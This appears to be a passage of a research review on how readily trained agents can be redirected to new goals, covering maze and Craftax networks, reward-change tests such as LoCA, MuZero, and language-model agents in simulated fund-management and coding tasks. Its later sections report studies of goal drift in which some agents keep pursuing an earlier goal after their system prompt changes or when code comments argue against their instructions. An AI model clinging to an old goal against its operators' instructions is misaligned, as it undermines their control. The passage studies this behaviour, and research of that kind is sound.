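The true success rate could be much higher than the table suggests, because scores vary between squares. If the mouse always went straight to 64.7 per cent of the squares and never to the rest, the average score would still be 0.647, but the success rate would be 64.7 per cent. For squares ten steps away, an average of 0.647 is therefore compatible with any rate of direct arrival from 1.3 to 64.7 per cent. The mouse may also pause or take a wrong turn and arrive later, which the score doesn't count as success. Measuring the real success rate would require letting the edited mouse run for a fixed time and counting how often it reached the target.

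A mouse that chooses at random among its five actions scores 0.2 on every square, so 0.2 is the baseline for judging low scores. When Mini and colleagues edited the seven most effective channels, the average score was about 0.9 for squares on the route to the top-right corner but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from that route. The edited mouse was little better than a random one at heading for those distant squares. It still did better than the unedited mouse at every distance, because the unedited mouse tends to head for the corner. Scores also fell as the mazes got larger, whichever channels they edited.

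### A new goal or a false sighting

These edits may change where the network registers the cheese rather than what it seeks. Another experiment by Mini and colleagues supports this reading. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference, a "cheese vector", from its activations. In many mazes, the mouse then behaved as if the cheese weren't there. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first.

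If the edit is a false sighting, it can send the mouse to many places, but it can't make the mouse avoid cheese or visit two squares in a particular order. The range of goals is wide in location but very narrow in other respects. The vectors were also limited in the direction they could push the mouse. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse seek cheese more. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse there, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away.

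A successful edit may also work through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this in two language models. Replacing the activation at one layer with its natural value for another task had less than 2 per cent of the effect of replacing it at all the remaining layers. Steering vectors worked, but they were 26 and 77 times as large as the typical natural change. By this standard, the swaps between mazes are better evidence about how the maze network works than the +5.5 edit, because they used values the network had produced itself.

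Edits at one layer may be less effective in larger models. Arghal and colleagues moved either the goal or the agent in small text mazes, then copied GPT-OSS-20B's activations from the altered maze into its run on the original. They tried three layers, and copying activations at just one of them never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying at every layer of the model always did. But copying every layer replaces so much of the computation that it is hardly a small edit.

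### A network with four targets

The closest follow-up to the maze experiment is *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target?*, which summarises a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town. The thesis project trained a smaller network on the game Heist, in which the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before it can reach a gem. The project then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent still took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

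Edits like those in the maze experiment were much less effective at redirecting this agent. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths. But adding the same number to every activation in a layer worked surprisingly well. In a late layer, adding 4.8 made the agent take the green key 94 per cent of the time. The best results for the other objects came from earlier layers, with 75 per cent for the red key and 50 per cent for the gem.

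One can calculate retained competence from these success rates. The unedited agent took something other than the blue key in at most 7 per cent of runs. Compared with an agent that always takes the target first, $R$ is therefore about 0.94 for the green key, between 0.73 and 0.75 for the red key and between 0.46 and 0.50 for the gem. These figures are the highest found in a search over many values, so they probably overstate how well the method works.

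None of the four objects is a held-out goal, and the edit may only be moving the agent along a sequence it has memorised. The network's activations rise each time the agent collects an object, so raising them artificially may imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. This wouldn't explain why lowering the activations in the late layer led the agent to the red key in up to 52 per cent of runs.

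Setting the activations to zero in three of the four arms sent the agent into the remaining arm in every test. This is the stronger evidence, since zero is within the network's normal range and the agent avoided the zeroed areas whatever object was there. This method controls where the agent goes only by ruling out the other places.

### Looking for goals in a Craftax agent

Craftax is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The player has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, and earns rewards for a long list of achievements. Many of these have prerequisites. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?*, which was inspired by Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search, used this game because chains of prerequisites might teach an agent to plan towards changing subgoals. The agent was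 a transformer with about 5 million weights and a memory of past observations, trained for a billion steps.

The researcher first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to look for goals in the activations. The probes predicted the next achievement, the next item the agent would gather, the next item it would craft, or the next square it would interact with. They were highly accurate, but so were similar probes given only the raw observation, because the screen and inventory usually make the next step obvious. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors also failed to make the agent pursue other goals.

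The researcher concluded that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. An agent that always heads for the nearest useful object would have a definite target at every moment, yet one could predict that target from the observation alone. Testing the probes when the observation doesn't determine the target, such as when two useful objects are equally close, would be more informative.

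Failed steering isn't strong evidence either. In Poupart and colleagues' two-route gridworld, a method that also steers with a classifier barely changed the agent's choice of route, but PGS did change it. Unlike the gridworld policy, the Craftax agent has a memory, so steering it may have failed for a different reason. Trying a gradient-based edit on the Craftax agent would help settle the question.

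### Transplanting weights

The researcher had more success changing the weights. They trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, while penalising large changes to its weights. They then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent and measured its average reward over 1,000 episodes.

Each of the twelve new rewards was for killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons; gathering coal, iron, stone or wood; making torches or arrows; or placing stone on water or lava. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained copy.

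Many of the same weights changed most in all five training runs for the same reward. Almost none would be common to all five by chance, so these weights weren't arbitrary. Training for zombies and training for skeletons also changed many of the same weights, as one would expect of two similar tasks. When the researcher transplanted the weights for two goals at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

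The researcher interprets the agent as having reflexes tied to particular goals, some of which a transplant strengthens, rather than general long-range reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal. Agents trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban do plan internally, according to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), so the lack of such reasoning may be particular to this agent or to Craftax.

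The researcher considers the weight results inconclusive, because the transplanted weights might instead evaluate how useful each action is for a goal. A third possibility is that they carry new skills. Fifty million steps may be enough for an agent to get better at hunting cows as well as more inclined to do it. The transplant would then show that a skill fits into a small number of weights, rather than that an old skill was put to a new use. Whichever explanation is right, nobody can use this method to give the agent a new goal without first training a copy to pursue it.

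### Old goals after retraining

The Craftax method depends on further training, so it matters whether that training replaces an old goal or only adds to it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Twelve trained on only one object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then a second. They put every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

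The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which one an agent would prefer in 89.7 per cent of the pairs not used to fit the scores. After a second round of training, agents still favoured features of their first goal, such as its shape, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. The Craftax researcher measured only the rewards for the new goals, which would not reveal such a leftover preference.

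A smaller, informal experiment trained one agent on a 4-by-4 grid with three keys and an obstacle. The training alternated between rewarding the blue key and the purple key, in phases of about 246,000 steps. The agent initially needed more than one phase to earn an average reward of about 0.9, but later it usually reached that level within a single phase after a switch.

The agent had evidently learned something useful for fetching both keys, probably how to move around and avoid the obstacle. But it had practised both goals many times. The experimenter hoped to edit the agent later to fetch a yellow key, a goal it had not trained on. Success at that would be much better evidence of retargetability.

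### Scoring the two agents

The scores below are constructed from the published results, because neither study combined range, retained competence and intervention size.

| | Maze network | Craftax agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goals tested | Every open square in a maze | 12 reward functions |
| Held-out goals | Most squares | 2 at most |
| Retained competence | At most 0.65 (one channel) or 0.70 (eleven), against an optimal policy | About 1, against the retrained copy |
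| Numbers changed | 1 or 11 activations | 500 to 50,000 weights |
| New training for each goal | None | 50 million steps |

For the maze network, most targets are held out in the sense that the cheese was never there during training. They are all the same kind of goal, though, and the published averages don't show how many squares reached any particular level of competence. An optimal mouse would have a path score of 1, so retained competence is

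$$R = \frac{0.647 - V_0}{1 - V_0}$$

where $V_0$ is the unedited network's average score. Mini and colleagues show these unedited scores as a heatmap, without an average. If $V_0$ were 0.5, $R$ would be 0.29 for one channel and 0.39 for eleven. It would reach the maximum in the table only if $V_0$ were zero. All these values are per step, and calculating $R$ from success rates could give very different results.

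The Craftax agent's score of about 1 shows only that the transplant recovered what the retrained copy had learned, because that copy is both the reference agent and the source of the transplanted weights. The score doesn't measure how good the copy was at the task. An agent trained from the start to accept many goals would be a more independent reference. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) reports success rates for such agents on a long list of Craftax goals. Their success rate was zero on many of the goals, so those goals would need another reference.

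The range of the twelve rewards is also narrower than it might seem, because the original training had already rewarded ten of the tasks the first time the agent did them in each game. Placing stone on water or lava had no such reward, but it helps the agent get around, so the agent may have practised that too.

The maze intervention is much smaller than the Craftax one. In the maze, the channel and the value stay the same for every target, so selecting one of the 256 positions takes eight bits. A full-sized maze has 625 squares, so some neighbouring squares share a position. In Craftax, storing 500 weights at 32 bits each, along with their locations in the network, takes about 23,000 bits, and storing 50,000 takes about 2 million, although choosing one of twelve goals needs fewer than four bits. As with other uncompressed edits, most of the stored bits may be unnecessary, but the maze network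 clearly has something closer to an input for its goal.

A useful next experiment, without any new training, would be to make heatmaps for all fifteen maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. The networks' cheese regions ranged from the single corner square to a 15-by-15 block, and the published heatmaps cover only the network with the 5-by-5 block. The two networks with the smallest regions didn't pursue cheese outside the corner. The new heatmaps would test part of Wentworth's argument, that agents trained on more varied goals should be easier to redirect.

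## Tests that change the reward in one place

The maze and Craftax experiments required access to the networks' activations or weights. Psychologists rarely have such access to an animal's brain, so they test for goals by observing behaviour. They change how much one outcome is worth to the animal, then watch what it does in a place where it has never experienced the change. If it behaves differently there, it has probably combined the new value with what it already knew about how to get that outcome. Reinforcement learning researchers have borrowed this method to test whether a trained agent changes its behaviour everywhere when a reward changes in one place.

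### Outcome devaluation in rats

The standard procedure, outcome devaluation, starts with training a rat to press a lever for sugar. In the version in *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*, the rats then drank sugar solution away from the lever, and half of them were injected with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill and puts them off the taste. Finally, the rats got the lever back for ten minutes, but pressing it delivered no sugar. An injected rat that presses to get sugar should now press less, even though pressing has never brought it sugar it dislikes, while one that presses out of habit should press as much as before.

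Experiments have found both patterns. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, experimenters reduced the value of one of two rewards by letting rats have their fill of it. The rats then pressed less on the lever for that reward, even while neither lever delivered anything. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned to avoid sugar pellets pressed as much as rats that had not while the levers delivered nothing, but pressed less once the levers delivered pellets again. Because feedback can change even a habit, the test has to withhold the rewards.

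Some experimenters score the result on a scale. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* uses a devaluation index, which is the difference between the number of presses on the two levers divided by the total number of presses. A rat that presses 30 times for the food it still wants and 10 times for the other food has an index of 0.5. An index of 0, which means the rat pressed both levers equally, suggests pure habit.

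An animal can also fail the test because it doesn't know which action leads to which outcome. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they knew to be worthless more often than healthy participants did. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome, so habit may not fully explain the result. An artificial agent can likewise fail because its world model is wrong or because it uses an accurate one poorly.

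### The LoCA test

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this idea into the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test. The agent moves around an environment with two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. At first T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 a reward of 2. Later the reward at T1 falls to 1. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. The test has three phases:

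1. The agent trains with rewards of 4 and 2, with starting points that let it learn about the whole environment, until its behaviour settles.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every run inside the zone, so it can discover the new reward but can't visit anywhere else. It gets no signal that the task has changed.
3. The agent again trains on the whole environment, with rewards of 1 and 2.

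This small change reverses the best behaviour almost everywhere. The grid that van Seijen and colleagues used is 25 squares long, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 3 per cent, so a reward halves in value after about 23 steps. Before the change, T1 is the better target unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T2, and after the change the same rule applies with T1 and T2 swapped.

Zero-shot agents are handed the new reward function, but a LoCA agent has to discover the new reward and then work out what it means for places it isn't visiting. An agent that manages this in Phase 2 will head for T2 as soon as Phase 3 begins. The original score therefore measured how much more training an agent needed in Phase 3. Van Seijen and colleagues paused training at regular intervals, started the agent roughly midway between T1 and T2, and recorded the fraction of runs $f_i$ in which it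 reached T2 within a time limit. The LoCA regret is

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (1 - f_i)\,\Delta_{\text{train}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training steps between evaluations. If evaluations 1,000 steps apart give fractions of 0.2, 0.7 and then 1 every time, the regret is (0.8 + 0.3) × 1,000 = 1,100 steps. An ideal agent has a regret of 0.

The table shows the regret of three kinds of learner on the grid. Two learn a model, but only one of these uses it to update its plans for every square. The third, Sarsa, learns the value of each action without a model. Van Seijen and colleagues imitated poor settings by reducing the size of each learning step to a tenth. They imitated a poor representation by adding irrelevant detail, which multiplied the number of situations by five, ten and two for the three learners, in the order of the table.

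| Learner | Standard | Smaller learning steps | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, plans for every square | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, plans for the current square only | 1,720 | 1,870 | 15,670 |
| Sarsa, no model | 14,920 | 134,820 | 26,300 |

### Why a verdict replaced the score

Two years later, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) replaced the regret score with a yes-or-no result in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. Van Seijen and one other member of the original team worked on the revision. If the paper's argument against the score is right, it may also apply to attempts to measure degrees of retargetability.

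They objected that the regret depended heavily on arbitrary choices, such as where the evaluation runs started and how long the agent had to reach T2. They also pointed out that in an environment with random events, even an optimal agent sometimes ends up at the wrong target, so its regret isn't zero. Their main objection was that the regret measures learning in Phase 3. In Phase 2, an agent can succeed only by applying what it learns in the zone to places it isn't visiting. In Phase 3 it visits those places again, and almost any learning algorithm will eventually improve there. How quickly it improves depends on many things besides its model, such as how well it represents the environment and how it explores.

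In the revised test, Wan and colleagues compare the agent's average reward in each phase, usually measured from starting points across the environment, with an optimal policy's. An agent is adaptive if it gets close to optimal in both Phase 1 and Phase 2, and non-adaptive if it does so only in Phase 1. If it never gets close to optimal in Phase 1, the test is inconclusive. Phase 3 is now optional and helps show whether an agent failed for a simpler reason, such as being unable to learn the new task at all.

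The original results support the objection to Phase 3. Sarsa couldn't carry information to unvisited squares with either step size, yet making its learning steps smaller multiplied its regret by nine. A learner with a model and a cluttered representation had about the same regret as Sarsa with a clean representation (15,670 and 14,920). A regret of zero identified the learner with a good model and thorough planning, whatever its settings, but the size of a regret above zero is hard to interpret.

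However, this argument applies only to grading agents by Phase 3. They can still be graded by their average reward in Phase 2, which Wan and colleagues plot throughout training. Even their verdict depends on how close to optimal counts as "close". We can calculate retained competence, $R(g)$, from the same rewards, using the unaltered agent's score on the new task as $V_0$ and an optimal policy as the reference. If we ignore discounting and any runs that start inside the zone, an agent that still goes to T1 earns 1 and an optimal agent earns 2. An agent that goes to T2 from 60 per cent of starting points and to T1 from the rest averages 1.6, so its $R$ is 0.6.

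### Three learners that start out equal

Wan and colleagues' own experiment shows what such a grade would add. They compared three learners on the grid, where one action in four now had the effect of a random action. All three kept a table of predictions and planned by updating one square's value at each step. For the learners that predict one step ahead, the update is

$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_a \Bigl( r_a + 0.97 \sum_{s'} p_a(s')\, V_{\text{old}}(s') \Bigr)$$

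where $r_a$ is the reward the model predicts for action $a$ in square $s$, and $p_a(s')$ is its predicted chance that the action leads to square $s'$. The factor 0.97 is the loss of 3 per cent for each step of delay. In words, a square is worth as much as the best action available there, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the next square.

| Learner | Model predicts | Square updated | Adapts in Phase 2? |
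|---|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | One step ahead | Any square, at random | Yes |
| mb-1-c | One step ahead | The current square | No |
| mb-2-r | Two steps ahead | Any square, at random | No |

All three did about equally well in Phase 1, so skill at a single task gave no warning of the difference.

The problem with mb-1-c is its planning. During Phase 2 the agent is always inside the zone, so it never updates the values of squares outside it. Those values still reflect a reward of 4 at T1, even though the agent's model has the correct reward of 1.

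The problem with mb-2-r is that its model predicts where the agent will be after two steps, but the second step depends on the policy the agent was following when it gathered the data. Suppose T2 is at the left end of a corridor and T1 at the right, and the agent learned in Phase 1 to go right. If it now considers stepping left, the model predicts a step left followed by the usual step right, which brings it back to where it started. This prediction is accurate for the old policy, but the agent can't use it to find a route to T2 unless T2 is very close. In the experiment, random moves made this less clear-cut.

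Sarsa failed too, but it earned more in Phase 2 than mb-1-c and mb-2-r because it kept going to T1 and collecting the reward of 1, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. With the same simplifications as before, $R$ would be about 0 for Sarsa, near −1 for mb-1-c and mb-2-r, and near 1 for mb-1-r. The yes-or-no verdict is the same for the first three. But mb-1-c scores worse than Sarsa even though it has a correct model and would need only a small change to its planning to adapt. $R$ can measure how well an agent performs after the change, but, as Wan and colleagues warned about the regret, it doesn't show how close the agent's design is to one that would adapt.

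Even a graded LoCA score would be a poor measure of the range of goals an agent can adapt to. Every LoCA experiment described here reduces the reward at T1 from 4 to 1, so the only new goal is reaching T2. That goal isn't clearly held out, because the agent already earned 2 for reaching T2 in Phase 1. A broader test would change rewards in many places, by different amounts, and count how many changes the agent adapted to.

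### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

Van Seijen and colleagues ran the first large test on MuZero, a system that matched the best programs at Go, chess and shogi by searching with a model it had learned. They used a version of Mountain Car in which an underpowered cart can either climb a hill (T1) or come almost to rest at the bottom (T2). With the best of six settings, MuZero had a regret of 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. When they trained MuZero on the new task from scratch, its regret was 15,210, higher than Sarsa's 12,550, so MuZero evidently gained a lot from the first two phases. But it wasn't an ideal planner, and part of the gain may have come from a better representation of the task.

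Wan and colleagues think MuZero has a form of mb-1-c's problem. MuZero learns the value of a position partly from values it calculated and stored when it visited nearby positions. During Phase 2 it visits only the zone, so the values it stored elsewhere still reflect the old reward. Some versions of MuZero use a technique called reanalyse, which recalculates stored values with the latest network, so this explanation is weaker for them.

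PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn models from images. PlaNet searches for a good sequence of actions before acting, while DreamerV2 trains its policy on experience that its model generates. PlaNet couldn't solve van Seijen and colleagues' Mountain Car task, so it received no score. Wan and colleagues then tested both agents on a simulated two-joint arm whose tip had to reach one of two targets, and neither agent adapted in Phase 2.

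The cause was the replay buffer, a store of past experience that the agent trains on repeatedly. When Wan and colleagues left the old experience in the buffer, the model's predicted reward at T1 stayed too high. When they cleared the buffer at the start of Phase 2 and refilled it with random runs from the new phase, the model learned the right reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. This problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, is common when neural networks train only on new data.

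### Forgetting only what has changed

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found a simple remedy. Their buffer discards the oldest experience from the same neighbourhood as the new one, whereas an ordinary buffer, when full, discards its oldest experience overall. To define neighbourhoods, they first train a small network to give similar codes to situations one action apart. In Phase 2, new experience from the zone then replaces old experience from the zone, and the rest stays in the buffer.

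With this buffer, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted on the arm task. A deep version of Dyna, an older method that also learns a model, adapted on Mountain Car and in a small grid world. DreamerV2's reward predictions show why. At the end of Phase 2, with a large ordinary buffer, it predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, still more than the 2 at T2, so even a perfect planner using these predictions would have gone to the wrong target. With a small ordinary buffer, it predicted T1 correctly but forgot T2. With local forgetting, it predicted both rewards roughly correctly.

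Another of their experiments shows that an agent can seem adaptive if the test ends too early. In the small grid world, two Dyna agents with large ordinary buffers came close to optimal performance in Phase 2 and then got worse. For a while, their buffers held enough new experience for the agents to correct their estimate of the reward at T1 and enough old experience for them to remember T2, but the old experience gradually disappeared.

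*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) again compared degrees of retargetability. It divided the environment into regions with similar rewards and gave each region its own model, or its own reward predictor within a shared model. These agents and those with local forgetting all passed the test, but the agents with partial models adapted much faster. A similar pattern held in harder versions with noisy rewards and a slippery zone. The comparison measured speed in Phase 2, unlike the original regret, so ordinary relearning outside the zone couldn't explain the difference.

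The remedies that help these agents pass the test fit it very closely. Alver and colleagues' agents consistently divided the environment into T1, T2 and everything else, which is how the test is built. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe LoCA as an analytical tool, not a benchmark, and note that the arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a target. They don't assume that their buffer would be enough for larger tasks. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) also argues that drawing past experience at random can make both Dreamer's model and its policy adapt more slowly.

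### Search with a model that fits one policy

MuZero shows most clearly that an agent can run an explicit search and still be hard to redirect. At each move it simulates possible futures with its learned model. Within the search, it repeatedly picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)}$$

where $z$ is the network's description of the situation, $Q$ is the action's estimated value, $N$ is how often the search has tried it and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The policy prior $\pi_\theta$ is a network's guess at which action the search will choose. If the prior gives one untried action a probability of 0.9 and another 0.01, the first gets a bonus 90 times as large. The search therefore spends most of its time on actions that MuZero would usually take anyway.

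*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studies 80 MuZero agents trained on three games: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout. It compares the rewards that the agents' learned models predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences earned. For the agent's own policy, the predictions were accurate over a few steps and got worse over longer sequences. Across all possible sequences of four or eight actions, the errors were larger for those the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft games, models from early in training also poorly predicted how well the agent's later, better policies would do. A search with such a model can therefore miss a good policy.

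To see how much this matters for planning, they gave every action the same prior probability, so that the prior would not steer the search. They also replaced the network's value estimates with simulated continuations, so that the results would depend mainly on the model. In the spacecraft game and Breakout, this search failed completely. In the pole game it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search using the game's true rules. Restoring the prior helped by keeping the search close to familiar actions, for which the model was more accurate. Even then, the search in Breakout did no better than following the prior alone.

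He and colleagues did not test MuZero on a new goal, but their results suggest that its learned model could be unreliable for planning toward one. The best plan for a new goal will often involve actions that the old policy rarely took, and the model is least reliable for those actions. The model might also lack information that the new goal requires, because MuZero trains it to predict rewards, values and its own choices, not what the agent will see next. MuZero's search procedure may be as general as A*, but A* searches a map that is accurate for every destination. He and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to agents that train their models differently.

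### Newer agents

The newest tests use language-model agents and measure whether an agent revises its beliefs when its environment changes, which is slightly different from what LoCA measures. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents had to work out which factors affected an outcome, and in which direction, while the rules changed. They were more reliable at noticing when one factor had replaced another than when a familiar factor now had the opposite effect. In 17.7 per cent of episodes they identified the replacements but missed the reversal, and in 4.1 per cent they identified the reversal but missed the replacements. A reversal is closer to the change at T1 in LoCA, where the place stays the same and only its value changes.

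*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models in 18 environments with 26 changes in total. For both kinds of change it compared, scores fell by about 36 points from the last task before the change to the first task affected by it. In 487 cases where an agent had correctly recorded the relevant facts before the change, agents were better at keeping facts that were still true than at updating those that weren't. This resembles DreamerV2's trouble with old experience, though a written record is much easier to inspect and correct than a network's weights.

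Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment on language-model agents that is closer to the original work with rats. They would train one copy of an agent briefly, and an identical copy at length, to earn rewards by responding to cues. They would then set one reward to zero in a separate phase, or tell the agents that the outcome had become worthless, and test both copies without feedback. If only the copy trained at length kept responding, that would suggest it had formed a habit.

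Unlike a rat, a language model has read descriptions of how habits work and might imitate them. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore also test an untrained copy that had only read an account of the training. If the copy behaved the same way, the experiment couldn't distinguish a habit produced by the training from a response that the description alone would produce. They also warn that an agent could solve a task this simple in many ways, so its behaviour alone reveals little about which one it uses. Where an agent's goal-directed and habitual parts can be separated, Schulz and Scheuber would switch off the pathway from cue to response and see whether the agent then stopped working for the worthless outcome.

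## Language-model agents given a new goal

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and anyone can redirect it by writing a sentence. This makes it look far more retargetable than the maze and Craftax networks. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT 5.5 maths problems, database queries, difficult search questions and bugs in real software. With the same weights and only the input text changed, it solved 99, 80, 65 and 86 per cent of them, respectively.

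These scores are good evidence that the model can pursue a wide range of goals, but little evidence that it can be redirected, because it had no earlier goal to give up. An agent could do well on all four kinds of task and still keep pursuing an old goal when somebody changes its instructions halfway through. The percentages also don't show whether the model is equally competent at each goal, since the tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that accepts a new goal may still pursue irrelevant things that look like goals.

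### A fund manager that has to switch

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. At each step, which represented three months, the agent read prices and news and then bought or sold shares. The researchers divided the companies into those that suited the goal of high profits and those that suited the goal of low emissions.

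In the goal-switching condition, the system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the model's input) gave low emissions as the main goal but told the agent to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. The simulation brought the fund to that size at a fixed step, whatever the agent did. The agent then had to check the fund's value, detect that the profit phase was over and switch goals. By this point more than 95 per cent of its portfolio was in profit-oriented shares, and it had ten steps to change that.

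One score measures drift through actions:

$$\text{GD}_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_e$ is the fraction of the available money that the agent put into low-emission shares after the switch. $\phi_b$ is the same fraction in a baseline run, where the agent pursued low emissions from the start. If the agent puts 80 per cent of the money into low-emission shares in the baseline run and 60 per cent after the switch, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues don't calculate retained competence, but it is easy to derive. If an agent that never switched would buy no low-emission shares, $V_0$ is zero and $R$ is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

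The other score measures drift through inaction. It compares the share of profit-oriented stock in the final portfolio with the share in the baseline, so an agent that spends all its new money correctly can still score badly if it keeps the stock it bought earlier, which the system prompt explicitly told it to sell.

Claude 3.5 Haiku often did this. Without pressure to keep pursuing profits, it bought almost entirely the right shares, but it left more of the old ones unsold after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs, including some with profit phases of over 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and some with emails urging it to keep seeking profits.

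The system prompt named both goals from the start, so these agents received no new instruction when it was time to switch. The test therefore measures how well an agent remembers a plan and notices when to act on it, as well as how completely it switches to the second goal.

### Distance in the text or imitation

The agents generally drifted more after longer profit phases. One possible reason is that the system prompt was then further back in the text. Another is that the text contained more examples of the agent seeking profits, and language models tend to continue patterns they have seen.

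Arike and colleagues tested the effect of distance by replacing the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. They then applied the usual pressure towards profits. Apart from Haiku's failure to sell, drift was much lower than with the profit phase, so distance alone explains little of the drift.

To test for imitation, the researchers kept the messages sent to the agent but replaced its replies and tool calls with random strings. Agents did worse after more of these examples, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to do worst. The researchers call this pattern suggestive, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies the random strings gets the maximum drift score without pursuing profits, so that score is weak evidence that an old goal persists.

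Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Inherited Goal Drift* because they used real investments instead of gibberish. They gave newer models, mostly from 2025, the goal of maximising profits, while messages urged them to cut emissions. On their own, these models hardly drifted. But when each took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt.

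Some of this apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini kept fully to its goal only when the prompt specified that the budget included shares the fund already held. Most models also recovered much better from GPT-4o mini's mistakes in a different task, a simulated hospital queue where the agents had to put insured patients first.

*From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports a similar persistence in research agents, which tended to open pages from a search even when the summaries already showed that the search had failed.

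### Rewriting the system prompt

Menon and colleagues also ran a test much closer to the definition of retargetability. An agent spent 15 steps maximising profits. They then changed the goal in its original system prompt to minimising emissions, without announcing the change, and let the same agent continue for 10 steps. Both phases included messages opposing the agent's current goal.

They measured the agent's drift from the profit goal at each step as

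$$\text{GD}_t = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{P_t - E_t}{T_t}$$

where $P_t$ is the money in profit-oriented shares, $E_t$ the money in low-emission shares and $T_t$ the total budget. The score is 0 if everything is in profit-oriented shares and 1 if everything is in low-emission shares. An agent with 10 per cent in the former and 90 per cent in the latter scores 0.9. An average above 0.8 over the last ten steps counted as adopting the new goal. Agents almost always committed fully to one goal or the other, so this yes-or-no measure loses little information.

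The GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models reliably adopted the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to, but the version of Sonnet that reasons in writing before it acts usually succeeded. The agents that failed may not have noticed the edit, or they may have treated 15 steps of earlier trading as a better guide to what to do. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

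Where an instruction appears may matter as much as its content. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, the system prompt set profit as the goal, and a user message immediately afterwards set low emissions as the goal. Standard Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user message, although it had ignored the low-emissions goal in the edited system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. This test had no earlier trading for the agent to imitate, so the instruction's location may only partly explain why Sonnet behaved differently in the two tests.

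### Goals that are harder to give

In the original trading simulation, agents were easier to push away from profits than from low emissions. With a plainly worded prompt and pressure towards the other goal, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models preferred low emissions or the messages against profits were more persuasive. Adding a few sentences of instruction to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift in every case.

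Saebo, Gibson and colleagues looked for such preferences more directly in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026). They gave three coding agents 12 programming requests and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, one instruction was to keep users' personal details in exported data, and its opposite was to remove them. The code contained comments arguing against whichever instruction the agent had.

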